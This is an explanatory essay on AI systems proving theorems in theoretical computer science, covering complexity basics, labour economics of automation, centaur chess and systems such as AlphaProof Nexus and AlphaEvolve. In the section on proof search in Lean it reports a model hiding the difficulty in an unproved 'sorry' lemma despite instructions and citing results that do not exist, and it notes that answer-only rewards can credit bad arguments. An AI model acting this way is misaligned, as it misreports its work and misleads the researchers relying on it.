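# Could AI outperform people across theoretical computer science research, and what would that mean for the field?

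## What is theoretical computer science research?

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of algorithms and of the resources, such as time and memory, that computation needs. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that turns any input of a stated kind into an answer. The field dates from 1936, when Alan Turing gave a mathematical definition of computation. Its results are theorems stating that some method always finds the answer within a given number of steps, or that no method can. Some have had large practical effects. *On the nature of the Theory of Computation (ToC)* (Wigderson, 2018) gives public-key cryptography, which made online commerce possible, as an example of theory arriving before practice.

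During 2026, AI systems settled many of the field's central open problems, and it is now unclear whether there will be any part of the research that AI does not do better or more cheaply than people. The answer depends on what the research consists of, and proving theorems is only part of it.

### Algorithms and running time

In theoretical computer science, a *problem* is an infinite family of questions. "Is 91 prime?" is one question in the problem of deciding whether any given whole number is prime. Theorists measure an algorithm's running time by counting elementary steps in the worst case, meaning the most steps that any input of length n requires. They care about how that number grows with n and ignore constant factors, so 3n² and 50n² count as the same growth, written O(n²).

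The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* compares two algorithms to show why it matters how fast the number of steps grows. Euclid's algorithm checks whether two numbers share a factor by dividing one by the other, keeping the remainder, and repeating. It needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit. Trial division looks for a number's factors by trying smaller numbers in turn. For 400-digit numbers, Euclid's algorithm needs at most about 2,000 divisions, while trial division can need about 10²⁰⁰, even if it stops at the square root. The input length n is the number of digits, so Euclid's algorithm runs in *polynomial time* (the steps grow like a fixed power of n) and trial division in *exponential time* (they grow like 2ⁿ or similar). Researchers in the field usually treat a problem as feasible if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

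An *upper bound* is a proof that a stated amount of resources is enough to solve a problem. It usually consists of an algorithm and an analysis of it. A *lower bound* is a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can solve the problem with less. Lower bounds are much harder to prove, because one good algorithm is enough to establish an upper bound, but a lower bound has to rule out every algorithm of that kind, including those nobody has thought of.

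### P, NP and conditional results

The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Richard Karp, a founder of the subject, uses jigsaws and Sudoku in the Bloomfield Science Museum's *P Versus NP* as examples of problems whose solutions seem hard to find but are easy to verify.

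The standard example in the field is 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many three-part conditions at once. Take four variables w, x, y and z, each of them true or false, and four conditions:

- x or y or z
- not-x or not-y or z
- x or not-z or w
- not-w or not-y or not-z

Making x true and y false satisfies all four, as anyone can confirm in a few seconds. With four variables there are only 16 assignments to try. With 100 there are about 10³⁰, though checking any one of them still takes a single pass through the list. So 3-SAT is in NP. Nobody knows whether it is in P. (If each condition has only two parts, a polynomial-time algorithm exists.)

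A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is an efficient method for solving A using any solver for B. Programmers often use reductions to save work. Theorists also use them to show that problems are hard. If A is hard and A reduces to B, then B is hard too. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would mean that every problem in NP is also in P.

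This is evidence that 3-SAT is hard, but it is not a lower bound. Because so few lower bounds are known, much of the field consists of *conditional results*, theorems that hold only if some unproved assumption is true. Wigderson calls conditional hardness "the next best thing". One popular assumption was the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward in 1999. ETH says that the worst-case time for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables for every algorithm. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) explains that hundreds of papers contain theorems of the form "if ETH is true, nobody can solve this problem faster than that". In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved ETH. The theorems remain valid as "if … then" statements, but on their own they are no longer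 a reason to think a problem is hard.

### The tasks that make up the research

In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo divided research into solving problems, which is glamorous, and verifying and explaining the solutions, which is less so. He said that until now mostly the same people had done both. A finer division is useful here because AI need not take over every task at the same time. The invention of NP-completeness included all seven tasks that make up research: modelling a situation, making definitions, choosing and posing questions, finding a proof or algorithm, checking it, explaining it, and connecting it to other work.

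Modelling means deciding which features of a situation to keep and which operations and resources to count. In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, Cook (1971) used Turing's machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time. He encoded every object as a string of symbols. For example, he wrote a network of points and links as the rows of its table of connections, separated by stars. To represent problems whose solutions are easy to check, he used a machine that can guess, and that accepts an input if any sequence of guesses leads it to an accepting state.

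The most important definition was reducibility. Cook imagined a machine that can pause, write down a question such as "is this string in the set T?", and receive the right answer in one step. A set S is *P-reducible* to T if some machine of this kind decides membership in S within a polynomial number of steps. A definition needs no proof, but this one let people compare the difficulty of two problems without knowing how hard either was. Conceptual contributions like this are easy to undervalue. Aaronson, Borodin and colleagues (2008), in *On evaluating conceptual contributions*, complained that the committees that select conference papers gave too much weight to technical difficulty, and that a new concept, once understood, seems to have been obvious all along. They suggested asking anyone who calls a concept obvious whether they found it obvious before reading the paper.

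Cook's paper also raised questions, the largest being whether any polynomial-time method can recognize tautologies, the formulas that are true under every assignment. This is equivalent to asking whether P equals NP, which is still open. A smaller question came from Cook's remark that he had been unable to show that testing for primes was as hard as the other problems on his list. In 2004 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a polynomial-time test for primes, which explains his difficulty. Researchers choose a question partly for what they might learn from the attempt even if it fails. Ryan Williams of MIT spent years trying to refute a stronger relative of ETH. His attempts failed, sometimes ridiculously, but in remarks reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* he credits them with the solutions to several other problems.

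Cook's proof starts with a guessing machine that runs for at most T steps on an input w. Cook introduced a true-or-false variable for every statement of the form "square s holds symbol i at step t", "the machine is in state i at step t" and "the machine is reading square s at step t". For a given machine there are roughly T² of these variables. The formula requires that at each step every square holds exactly one symbol, and that the machine is in one state and reads one square. It also requires that the tape starts with w on it, that each step follows from the one before by the machine's rules, and that the machine reaches an accepting state. An assignment that satisfies the formula is a complete record of an accepting run, so the formula has a solution exactly when the machine accepts w. Since T is polynomial in the length of w, writing the formula down takes polynomial time, and every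 problem in NP therefore reduces to satisfying a formula.

One more trick leads to 3-SAT. The condition "a or b or c or d" can give way to "a or b or p" together with "not-p or c or d", where p is a new variable, and repeating this shortens every condition to three parts. (Cook did all this for the mirror-image problem of tautologies, but the construction is the same.)

The proof was checked informally, as proofs usually are. Cook wrote that the formula's properties were now straightforward to verify, and left that to the reader. Tim Rohlfs, who later transcribed the typescript, corrected a mislabelled index and a reference to a theorem that does not exist. Neither error affects the result, and a human reader corrects such errors almost without noticing.

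Cook explained the theorem by comparing it with the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Turing had shown no algorithm can solve. Cook wrote that recognizing tautologies has the same place among efficiently checkable problems as the halting problem has in the older theory without time limits. A shorter explanation has lasted better. In *What Is Theoretical Computer Science?*, Vardi credits NP-completeness with clarifying the difference between checking solutions and finding them. Impagliazzo would rank the task of explaining results higher than its unglamorous reputation suggests. He told The Standard that the thought process people share along with a solution is often worth more than the solution.

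Most of the theorem's influence came through connections that other people made. *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* (Johnson, 2012) recounts that Leonid Levin had introduced the concept independently, and that Karp published the first demonstration of how widely it applied a year after Cook's paper. Karp's list included classic packing, routing and scheduling problems that had looked unrelated. Wigderson reports that by 2018, a search for scientific publications mentioning NP-completeness along with physics, biology or chemistry returned about a million hits.

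The tasks can also lie years apart. In the mid-1980s László Babai and, independently, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined *interactive proofs*, in which a checker with limited time and random coin flips questions an all-powerful prover until the evidence is overwhelming. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* recalls that the new definition seemed only slightly more powerful than NP, and that a result by Fortnow and Sipser discouraged people from trying to show otherwise. On 27 November 1989, about five years after the definition, Noam Nisan e-mailed a few friends a theorem about a variant with several provers. Within about two weeks Nisan and three others had a version for one prover. On 26 December, a month after Nisan's e-mail, Adi Shamir announced that every problem a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof.

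Researchers also differ in which of these tasks they care about. *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (Fortnow, 2026) describes some who enjoy seeing new ideas, some who like to create good questions and models, some who love the struggle for a proof, and some who would rather teach.

### Lean and reasoning models

Lean is a formal language for mathematics, together with a program that checks proofs written in it. A human or AI author writes the definitions, theorem and proof, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic from axioms and earlier results. Translating ordinary mathematical prose into such a language is called *formalization*, and the product is a *machine-checked proof*. Researchers told Nature that this is safer than asking a language model to look for mistakes, since language models miss many errors and report some that are not there.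 But Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from the intended one. If a formalization measured the size of a number by its value instead of its number of digits, Lean would correctly accept a proof that factoring takes polynomial time, because trial division does by that measure. This is why Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology, whom Tamindir quotes on the disproof of ETH, said that people must still compare the statement in Lean with the one in the paper. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, though still one strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Acceptance by Lean also does not make a proof readable. Physics World reports that the mathematician David Bessis has argued that people cannot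 always follow such proofs and so lose some of the insight that a new proof normally brings.

A reasoning model is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) with further training to work through a problem at length before it answers. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model of this kind solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad under the contestants' conditions. Storyboard18's *AI thinks like a mathematician! OpenAI model solves olympiad problems* (2025) noted that it was a general-purpose model, not a system built for mathematics. Researchers can give these models open problems in much the same way. A computer scientist describes in *Even more on AI and math* how a colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro an open problem and suggested that it first try to prove NP-hardness. The model ran for nearly an hour and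 produced a proof more than seven pages long on its first attempt. It did not solve a second open problem. The output is ordinary mathematical prose, which may be wrong, so somebody still has to check it or have it formalized.

### How the field differs from mathematics and from laboratory science

Vardi compares theoretical computer science to theoretical physics, which is highly mathematical but has to explain and predict the real world, and which discards theories that fail to. He thinks it is harmful to view the field as a branch of mathematics, even though its results are theorems. Wigderson is more relaxed about the mixture, which he attributes to the field's origins in both engineering, which is young, impatient and guided by practice and utility, and mathematics, which is old, patient and guided by aesthetics and abstraction. Engineering keeps supplying situations to model, such as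 private databases, computation handed over to a cloud provider, and networks of small sensors, and theoretical computer scientists, unlike pure mathematicians, have to care whether their models resemble those situations.

Theoretical computer science also relies on conditional results more than mathematics does. Mathematicians also prove theorems that assume an open conjecture, but whole subfields of theoretical computer science do little else. Most of cryptography assumes that certain problems are hard, and so does fine-grained complexity, which studies exact running times within P and developed partly around the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Refuting one assumption can therefore change the standing of hundreds of papers, even though their proofs are correct.

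Unlike experimental science, theoretical computer science needs no laboratory. A biologist with a promising idea must still grow cells and wait, but a theorist's finished proof can be checked using only its text and earlier texts. An AI system could therefore, in principle, both find and check proofs entirely on a computer.

Modelling is the exception, at least if Vardi's standard is the right one. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet programs now routinely solve very large industrial instances of it. Williams describes these programs as an engine for verification, which means confirming that a system does what it should. The theory of NP-completeness concerns the worst case and does not predict this success. Explaining it would take a new model of real instances, and someone would have to test that model against the instances that industry produces.

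## What would it mean for people to have no comparative advantage?

A producer has an *absolute advantage* in making something if it makes more of it than another producer does in the same time or at the same cost. It has a *comparative advantage* if it gives up less of other output than the other producer does to make the same amount. If AI becomes better than people at every research task, it will have an absolute advantage in all of them, but people may still have useful work to do. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that a producer who is worse at everything can still have something to offer.

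In Ricardo's example, a unit of cloth takes 100 English workers or 90 Portuguese workers a year to make. A unit of wine takes 120 English workers or 80 Portuguese workers. Portugal is better at making both, but England gives up 1.2 units of cloth for each unit of wine it makes, while Portugal gives up only about 0.9. Both countries gain if England makes the cloth, Portugal makes the wine, and they trade.

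The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in an hour an AI system can write 20 proofs or 10 explanations, and a person can write 0.1 proofs or 0.2 explanations of the same quality. The AI is 200 times as fast at proving and 50 times as fast at explaining. In the time each takes to write one explanation, the AI could write two proofs and the person could write half a proof. The person gives up fewer proofs for each explanation, and so has a comparative advantage in explaining.

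If the person spends an hour writing 0.2 of an explanation, the AI saves 72 seconds, in which it can write 0.4 of a proof. The person could have written only 0.1 of a proof in that hour, so the two produce more if the person specializes in explaining. But if AI time costs $50 an hour, those 72 seconds are worth $1, and nobody who can buy AI time at that price has a reason to pay more for the person's hour. For the person's hour to be worth $40, AI time would have to cost $2,000 an hour, or the AI would have to take four hours to write each explanation at the $50 price.

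Comparative advantage disappears only if the person can produce nothing usable, or if both producers face exactly the same trade-off. In the example, the trade-offs would match if the AI wrote 40 explanations an hour instead of 10. That would be a coincidence, and with more than two tasks, several such coincidences would have to occur at once. People will therefore almost always have a comparative advantage in the strict sense, but this tells them very little about their prospects. In *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (Pethokoukis, 2022), Korinek says the principle predicts mutually beneficial exchange, but not that workers will earn enough from it to live on.

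### Three thresholds

People who say that humans will have no comparative advantage over AI probably have one of these in mind:

- The *task threshold*: AI does every research task better than any person, or equally well and faster.
- The *team threshold*: adding a person to an AI system no longer improves on what the system produces alone.
- The *cost threshold*: a person's contribution is worth less than it costs, counting both pay and any AI time that the person uses up.

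The worked example is past the task threshold, and it is past the cost threshold for anyone who earns more than $1 an hour. It is not past the team threshold, because the person and the AI together still produce slightly more than the AI alone.

If AI passes the team threshold, it also passes the cost threshold, because it isn't worth paying a salary to someone who contributes nothing. Apart from that, AI can pass one threshold without passing another. For example, a person might still be the best in the world at posing questions in some narrow area where nobody values the answers. AI would then have passed the cost threshold for that person but not the task threshold. Predictions that AI will "surpass" researchers are most naturally read as being about the task threshold, while worries about replacement are about the cost threshold.

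### Hard cases

AI can also pass the task threshold well before the team threshold. Suppose an AI system overlooks 1% of the errors in the proofs it checks, and a person overlooks 10%. The AI is the better checker, but if the two overlook errors independently, only 0.1% of errors get past both, so the person is still useful. Replacing the person with a second AI system that independently overlooks 2% of errors would reduce that to 0.02%, and would probably be cheaper. Adding the person back would help further, but by less. How long people remain useful as checkers therefore depends on whether they overlook different errors from AI systems, and on whether AI systems overlook different errors from each other.

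Scarce computing power affects only the cost threshold. Imagine a department that has 100 hours of AI time a month and cannot buy more. The AI is as good as before, and an hour of human explaining still frees 72 seconds of its time, but scarcity changes how much those seconds are worth. If the department would pay $2,000 for another hour of AI time, the person's hour is worth $40. But this protection is fragile. If a better model needs half as much computing for each explanation, the value of the person's hour halves, unless the price of computing rises to compensate.

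A person who makes mistakes can slow the team down even when working for free. Suppose the AI has to read each of the person's explanations before anyone relies on it. Reading one takes two minutes, and three in four are so flawed that the AI has to write a new one, which takes six. The AI then spends an average of six and a half minutes per explanation, half a minute more than if it had worked alone. On the original figures the person still has a comparative advantage in explaining, but those figures don't include the time spent checking.

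The person might do better to write proofs in Lean, which can check them using almost no AI time. If the person can still write 0.1 proofs an hour, each hour of their work saves the AI 18 seconds, worth 25 cents. So the best job for a person may be one where catching mistakes takes little AI time, even if the person is faster, relative to the AI, at another job.

The cost threshold also assumes that somebody can choose between paying a person and paying for computing, which is often false in academic research. 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* imagines an AI that writes papers as appealing as those of Edward Witten, the leading string theorist, and doubts that universities would dismiss any physicists as a direct result. Universities have separate budgets for hiring and equipment, and they do not only try to maximize research output. Researchers could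 therefore keep their jobs for some time after AI had passed all three thresholds. They could also lose them earlier, if somebody who already wanted cuts used AI as the excuse.

### Human and machine teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working alongside machines that can beat them. IBM's Deep Blue computer defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. A year later Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. "Freestyle" tournaments followed, open to any combination of people and chess programs (called engines). Teams that combined the two became known as centaurs. Amateurs who were good at using engines won the first big event, in 2005, ahead of grandmasters.

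It is less clear that the teams were better than engines alone. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a complexity theorist who also studies chess, used a stronger 2013 engine to grade 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers from the same years. When he ranked the performances by how often the moves matched the later engine's choices, freestyle teams had 85 of the top 100. When he ranked them by average size of error, the teams did slightly worse than the computers. In 2017 an engine playing alone won a large freestyle tournament, and the best team of people and engines came third.

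The human partners usually contributed by deciding which program to trust when two disagreed, rather than by using their own chess judgment, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). The post describes a newer Google DeepMind system in which software makes that choice too. It combines up to ten differently trained programs and switches to another when one gets stuck. The system plays better than DeepMind's earlier chess program, AlphaZero, does alone.

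People lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) is a first-hand account by the winner of the 32nd world championship. In 2017, Edwards won a game with a prepared new move that engines and other players had missed because it seemed at first to lose a piece, though deeper analysis showed it was strong. Engines based on neural networks then removed most such opportunities. In the world final, Edwards had only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game, Edwards spent 37 moves coaxing an opponent into advancing one pawn, as part of a plan too long for engines to find. The next stage would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules, so Edwards changed plans and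 the game was drawn anyway.

The next final ran from 2022 to 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins, all due to the death of one of the players. Ten people shared the title. This shows that no human partner could add enough to beat another well-equipped team. People may still have added something without winning, because chess is very probably a draw with best play, and when both sides play close to that level, even the better one cannot win.

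Human-machine teams seem to have kept some advantage for 10 to 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, depending on which evidence one trusts. That is somewhat longer than the limit that the writer Gwern Branwen proposed. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports Gwern's view that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than 10 years before the human becomes a liability. One commenter objected that nobody can generalize so easily from games with fixed options and full information. Gwern replied that in that case Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should not have done so either. The reply is fair, since people had cited such teams as a reason to expect humans to stay relevant, but it doesn't show that research is like chess.

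Some differences between chess and research favour people. Researchers choose questions and explain answers, which chess players don't have to do. A chess team must commit to one move, so a person who wrongly overrules the engine can lose the game, whereas a research team that tries a person's bad idea loses only the time it took to check. Research also has no ceiling like the draw in chess, because there are always more theorems to prove, so a small human contribution can still count.

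However, at least one difference suggests that the period in which mixed teams do best could be shorter for finding proofs than it was in chess. Centaurs were useful partly because engines disagreed and neither could prove that it was right. If two AI systems disagree about whether a proof works, and one of them can produce a version that Lean accepts, no human has to settle the disagreement. People may still have to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one.

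### Wages when AI can do all the work

Economists have worked out what human labour would be worth in an economy where AI can do everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives the clearest version, and it is the $1 calculation extended to all work. (Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, the AI company.) The model assumes that some finite amount of computing can replicate any human task, including physical and social ones, and that the world's computing power grows without limit. It also assumes competitive markets, in which people and computers earn what they add to output. For each task ω, the amount of work done is

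X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power spent on the task, and α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human labour. Human work and computing are therefore interchangeable within a task, at a rate of α. People do best in whichever of their tasks has the highest α, because that saves the most computing. Their wage tends towards that α multiplied by the price of computing. In the worked example, α is 18 seconds of AI time for an hour of proving and 72 seconds for an hour of explaining, which gives the wage of $1.

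Restrepo also explains why AI would take on even the tasks in which people have a comparative advantage. Suppose AI did all the proving and people did all the explaining. As computing power grew, AI would produce more proofs, but the number of explanations would stay at what people could write. If the field cannot progress without more explanations, they are what Restrepo calls a *bottleneck*, and it becomes worthwhile to have AI write them too. In Ricardo's own example, too, only one of the two countries has to specialize. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

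Tasks that are not bottlenecks are *supplementary*, and some of these may stay entirely human because they pay less than it would cost to automate them. Restrepo lists advancing science among the likely bottlenecks, but suggests that academic economics may be supplementary. In theoretical computer science, explanations for human readers may be supplementary if the field's aim is more theorems, but they are a bottleneck if its aim is human understanding.

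In the model, labour's share of total income falls to zero, but wages do not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ a second. Even ten billion people at the top of that range would supply only about one part in 10²⁶ of the total. In an extension of the model to science, scientists' work is likewise added to the computing power devoted to research, so the growth of knowledge would hardly change if they all stopped.

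How wages change depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, people move gradually from task to task and their pay changes smoothly. If the limit is missing methods, each task is automated suddenly, once somebody works out how. People who can do the last bottleneck task then earn a premium because they are scarce, and lose it when that task is automated. Theoretical computer science in 2026 looks more like the second case, since new models brought old problems within reach quite abruptly. If so, a high value on human explanation or judgment today is weak evidence that AI is far from the cost threshold.

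Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher than before advanced AI, provided that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Other work is less optimistic. In Korinek and Suh's model, from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do and machines reach it. Resources in fixed supply may deepen the fall. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) expect that if machines can do virtually all valuable work, labour income may shrink enough to undermine tax systems that rely on it.

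These results are for the long run, and the next few years look different. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own institute, models the US economy up to 2030 with only part of the work automated. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs than they would have been without AI, and 34% higher in other jobs. The paper gives no probability for this scenario. It finds that automating research adds little to growth by 2030, partly because physical tasks hold research back. Theoretical computer science has almost no physical tasks, so this limit would hardly apply to it.

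Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that in every canonical model, sufficiently advanced automation pushes labour's share of income towards zero, but questions whether this has to happen. It might not if human work turns out to be a luxury, which in economics means something on which people spend a growing share of their income as they get richer. Restrepo's model excludes this by assuming that enough computing can make up for any missing "human touch", as with an AI therapist so good that nobody would insist on a person. That assumption may well be right for therapy or medicine, but it is less obvious for research whose readers care that a person found the proof, or that somebody understands it.

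## How do AI systems find proofs and algorithms?

AI systems find proofs and algorithms largely by trial and error. They generate candidates, test them, and use the results to generate better ones. How well this works depends on how quick and reliable the test is. A reasoning model writes ordinary mathematical prose, which another model or a person has to judge. A formal prover writes proofs in Lean, which accepts or rejects each one. An evolutionary system writes programs, and a separate scoring program ranks what they produce.

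### Reasoning models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and picks each from a list of probabilities. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. The trainer takes a problem with a known answer and has the model attempt it several times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In one common version of the method, its *advantage* is

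Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of all the attempts)

Training then makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Trainers therefore need problems that the model solves only sometimes, and harder ones as it improves.

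The model can learn to solve problems without being shown how. Training makes it more likely to try special cases, drop an approach that isn't working and recheck calculations, because attempts that include these steps succeed more often. The extra steps are also one reason these models reason at such length.

A bad argument that happens to reach the right number earns the full reward, because the reward depends only on the final answer. Proof problems have no final answer to compare, so training on them needs a grader. The grader can be Lean or another model with a marking scheme, but the model makes mistakes.

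The simplest way to get better results from a trained model is to run it many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 2%, a hundred attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. The real gain is smaller because attempts by the same model tend to miss the same ideas.

A person or a model also has to pick out the correct attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 attempted proofs are correct, and that a critic model accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. It would accept 18 correct proofs and 49 wrong ones, so only about 27% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. If it accepted only 0.1% of wrong proofs, about one of the 19 it accepted would be wrong, so at this stage a better critic would help more than a better prover.

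The model can also use the critic's objections to repair its proof. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) shows that a simple system can do this. The system's prompt contains the model's previous reasoning, its proposed proof, and feedback from either Lean or a reviewing model. Prose proofs get feedback only from the reviewing model, which may overlook an error for the same reason that the prover made it. OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

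The amount of parallel work behind a result varies widely. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* relays a report that a single AI agent, answering a single prompt, produced nearly all the results that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI had earlier used many agents in parallel, and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

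The prompts can be crude. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks, only required telling the model not to give up. The newsletter thezvi quotes a line from the October prompt telling the model to present a full solution even if the problem is "open". Such lines presumably help because a model that has read that a problem is open will otherwise stop early.

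### Proof search in Lean

A proof in Lean is a sequence of *tactics*, which are commands that each change the list of *goals* still to prove. Suppose the goal is that the sum of two even numbers is even. One tactic writes the numbers as 2m and 2n. The goal is now to find a whole number k with 2m + 2n = 2k. Another tactic proposes m + n for k, and a third does the arithmetic, which leaves no goals and completes the proof. If a step is wrong, Lean gives an error message showing where the proof failed. The placeholder tactic "sorry" closes any goal without proving it. Authors use it to sketch a proof, but they must replace every "sorry" before the proof is finished.

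Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treated proving a theorem in Lean as a game. Each position is a list of goals, each move is a tactic, and the player wins by emptying the list. The system learned which moves to try through reinforcement learning, with a reward when Lean accepted its proof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes AlphaProof as the pioneering agent of its kind and reports that it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

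Its successor, AlphaProof Nexus, uses a general language model to direct the proof search. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions. In the basic one, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately. Each receives a Lean file with the theorem stated and "sorry" in place of the proof. Markers limit which parts of the file it can edit, so it cannot make the theorem easier. The model reasons in prose and edits the file, Lean checks it, and any error message guides the next edit. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model adds a note on what it learned, and the next session starts from there.

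The second version can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. The third lets the copies build on each other's unfinished proofs. Lean can't identify the promising ones because it only checks whether a proof is complete, so a cheaper model compares the drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these comparisons into Elo ratings, like those used for chess players. The fourth version combines both additions.

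One of the problems this version solved, open since 1996, concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the proportion of whole numbers that are such sums stays above some positive level as one counts higher. In the attempt that Tsoukalas and colleagues reproduce, the model guessed that it does not and outlined a proof with several steps missing. AlphaProof filled in all but one in about ten minutes. The model judged the remaining step too big and split it up, planning first to find powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide and then to show that the sums leave large gaps at those scales. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved every step.

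The fourth version solved 9 of the 353 problems attempted from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars for each success. That figure leaves out the cost of the 344 failures. When the team went back and ran the basic version on the same nine problems, it solved all of them. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems and about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. AlphaProof alone solved none, and neither did the basic loop with smaller language models. Most of the power evidently came from the general model and from Lean's error messages, and the specialized prover mattered less. (Since the team chose the nine because the full version had solved them, the comparison cannot show what the basic version might have solved instead.)

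In failed attempts, the model often moved the whole difficulty into a helper statement that nearly restated the theorem, then left that statement unproved using Lean's placeholder "sorry". It kept doing this even when told not to. It also cited results from the literature that did not exist. A hurried referee might miss either problem in a prose proof, but in Lean both leave a visible gap.

The same system can look for an algorithm and its proof together. For a method that solves a class of optimization problems in repeated small steps, the team let the model change the schedule of step sizes. The model found a new schedule and a proof that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, a faster rate than was previously guaranteed.

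### Automatic formalization

A system that searches in Lean can only work on problems already stated in Lean. Automatic formalization removes this restriction by using AI to translate the statement alone or a whole proof. Lean cannot check whether the translated theorem means the same as the original, so *AIProver* (2026) uses a separate judge for that. Tsoukalas and colleagues used Gemini to translate 492 open questions about number sequences. As a partial safeguard, they required their system to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms before it attempted the question. The system proved 44 conjectures that people then confirmed were new and correctly translated.

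Long proofs need more organization. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), one agent tries to prove a statement, and if the statement is too hard, a second agent breaks it into helper statements. Between sessions, the system keeps a record of which statements depend on which, so no single run has to hold the whole proof.

A proof can become far longer when it is translated into Lean. An OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points in the plane took 18 pages of prose. The research group Epoch AI reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized. AlphaProof Nexus's successes cluster in areas such as combinatorics and number theory because Lean's library already covers them extensively.

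Automatic formalization lets a laboratory search for proofs in ordinary language and still have them checked reliably in Lean. While searching, the model can skip routine steps and borrow from any field, and it translates only the proofs it finds. OpenAI used this approach for ten results that it announced in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each one. SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the placeholder Lean accepts for a missing proof.

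### AlphaEvolve and the search for gadgets

Some theorems depend on finding one good finite object, such as a network with unusual properties. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, is designed to find such objects by evolving programs that search for them, rather than the objects themselves. A person supplies a starting program and a scorer that rates the objects the program produces. A language model reads earlier programs with their scores and proposes a changed version. The system runs the new program, scores its output and adds the program to the pool. It then picks a varied set of high-scoring programs for the next prompt, and the cycle repeats.

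Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, applied AlphaEvolve to *hardness of approximation*, the study of whether even near-optimal solutions are hard to find. One such problem, MAX-3-CUT, is to give each point in a network one of three colours so that as many links as possible join points of different colours. The best known efficient algorithms guarantee about 0.836 of the maximum. A hardness theorem shows that guaranteeing a certain fraction of the maximum is NP-hard, and the theorem is stronger when that fraction is lower.

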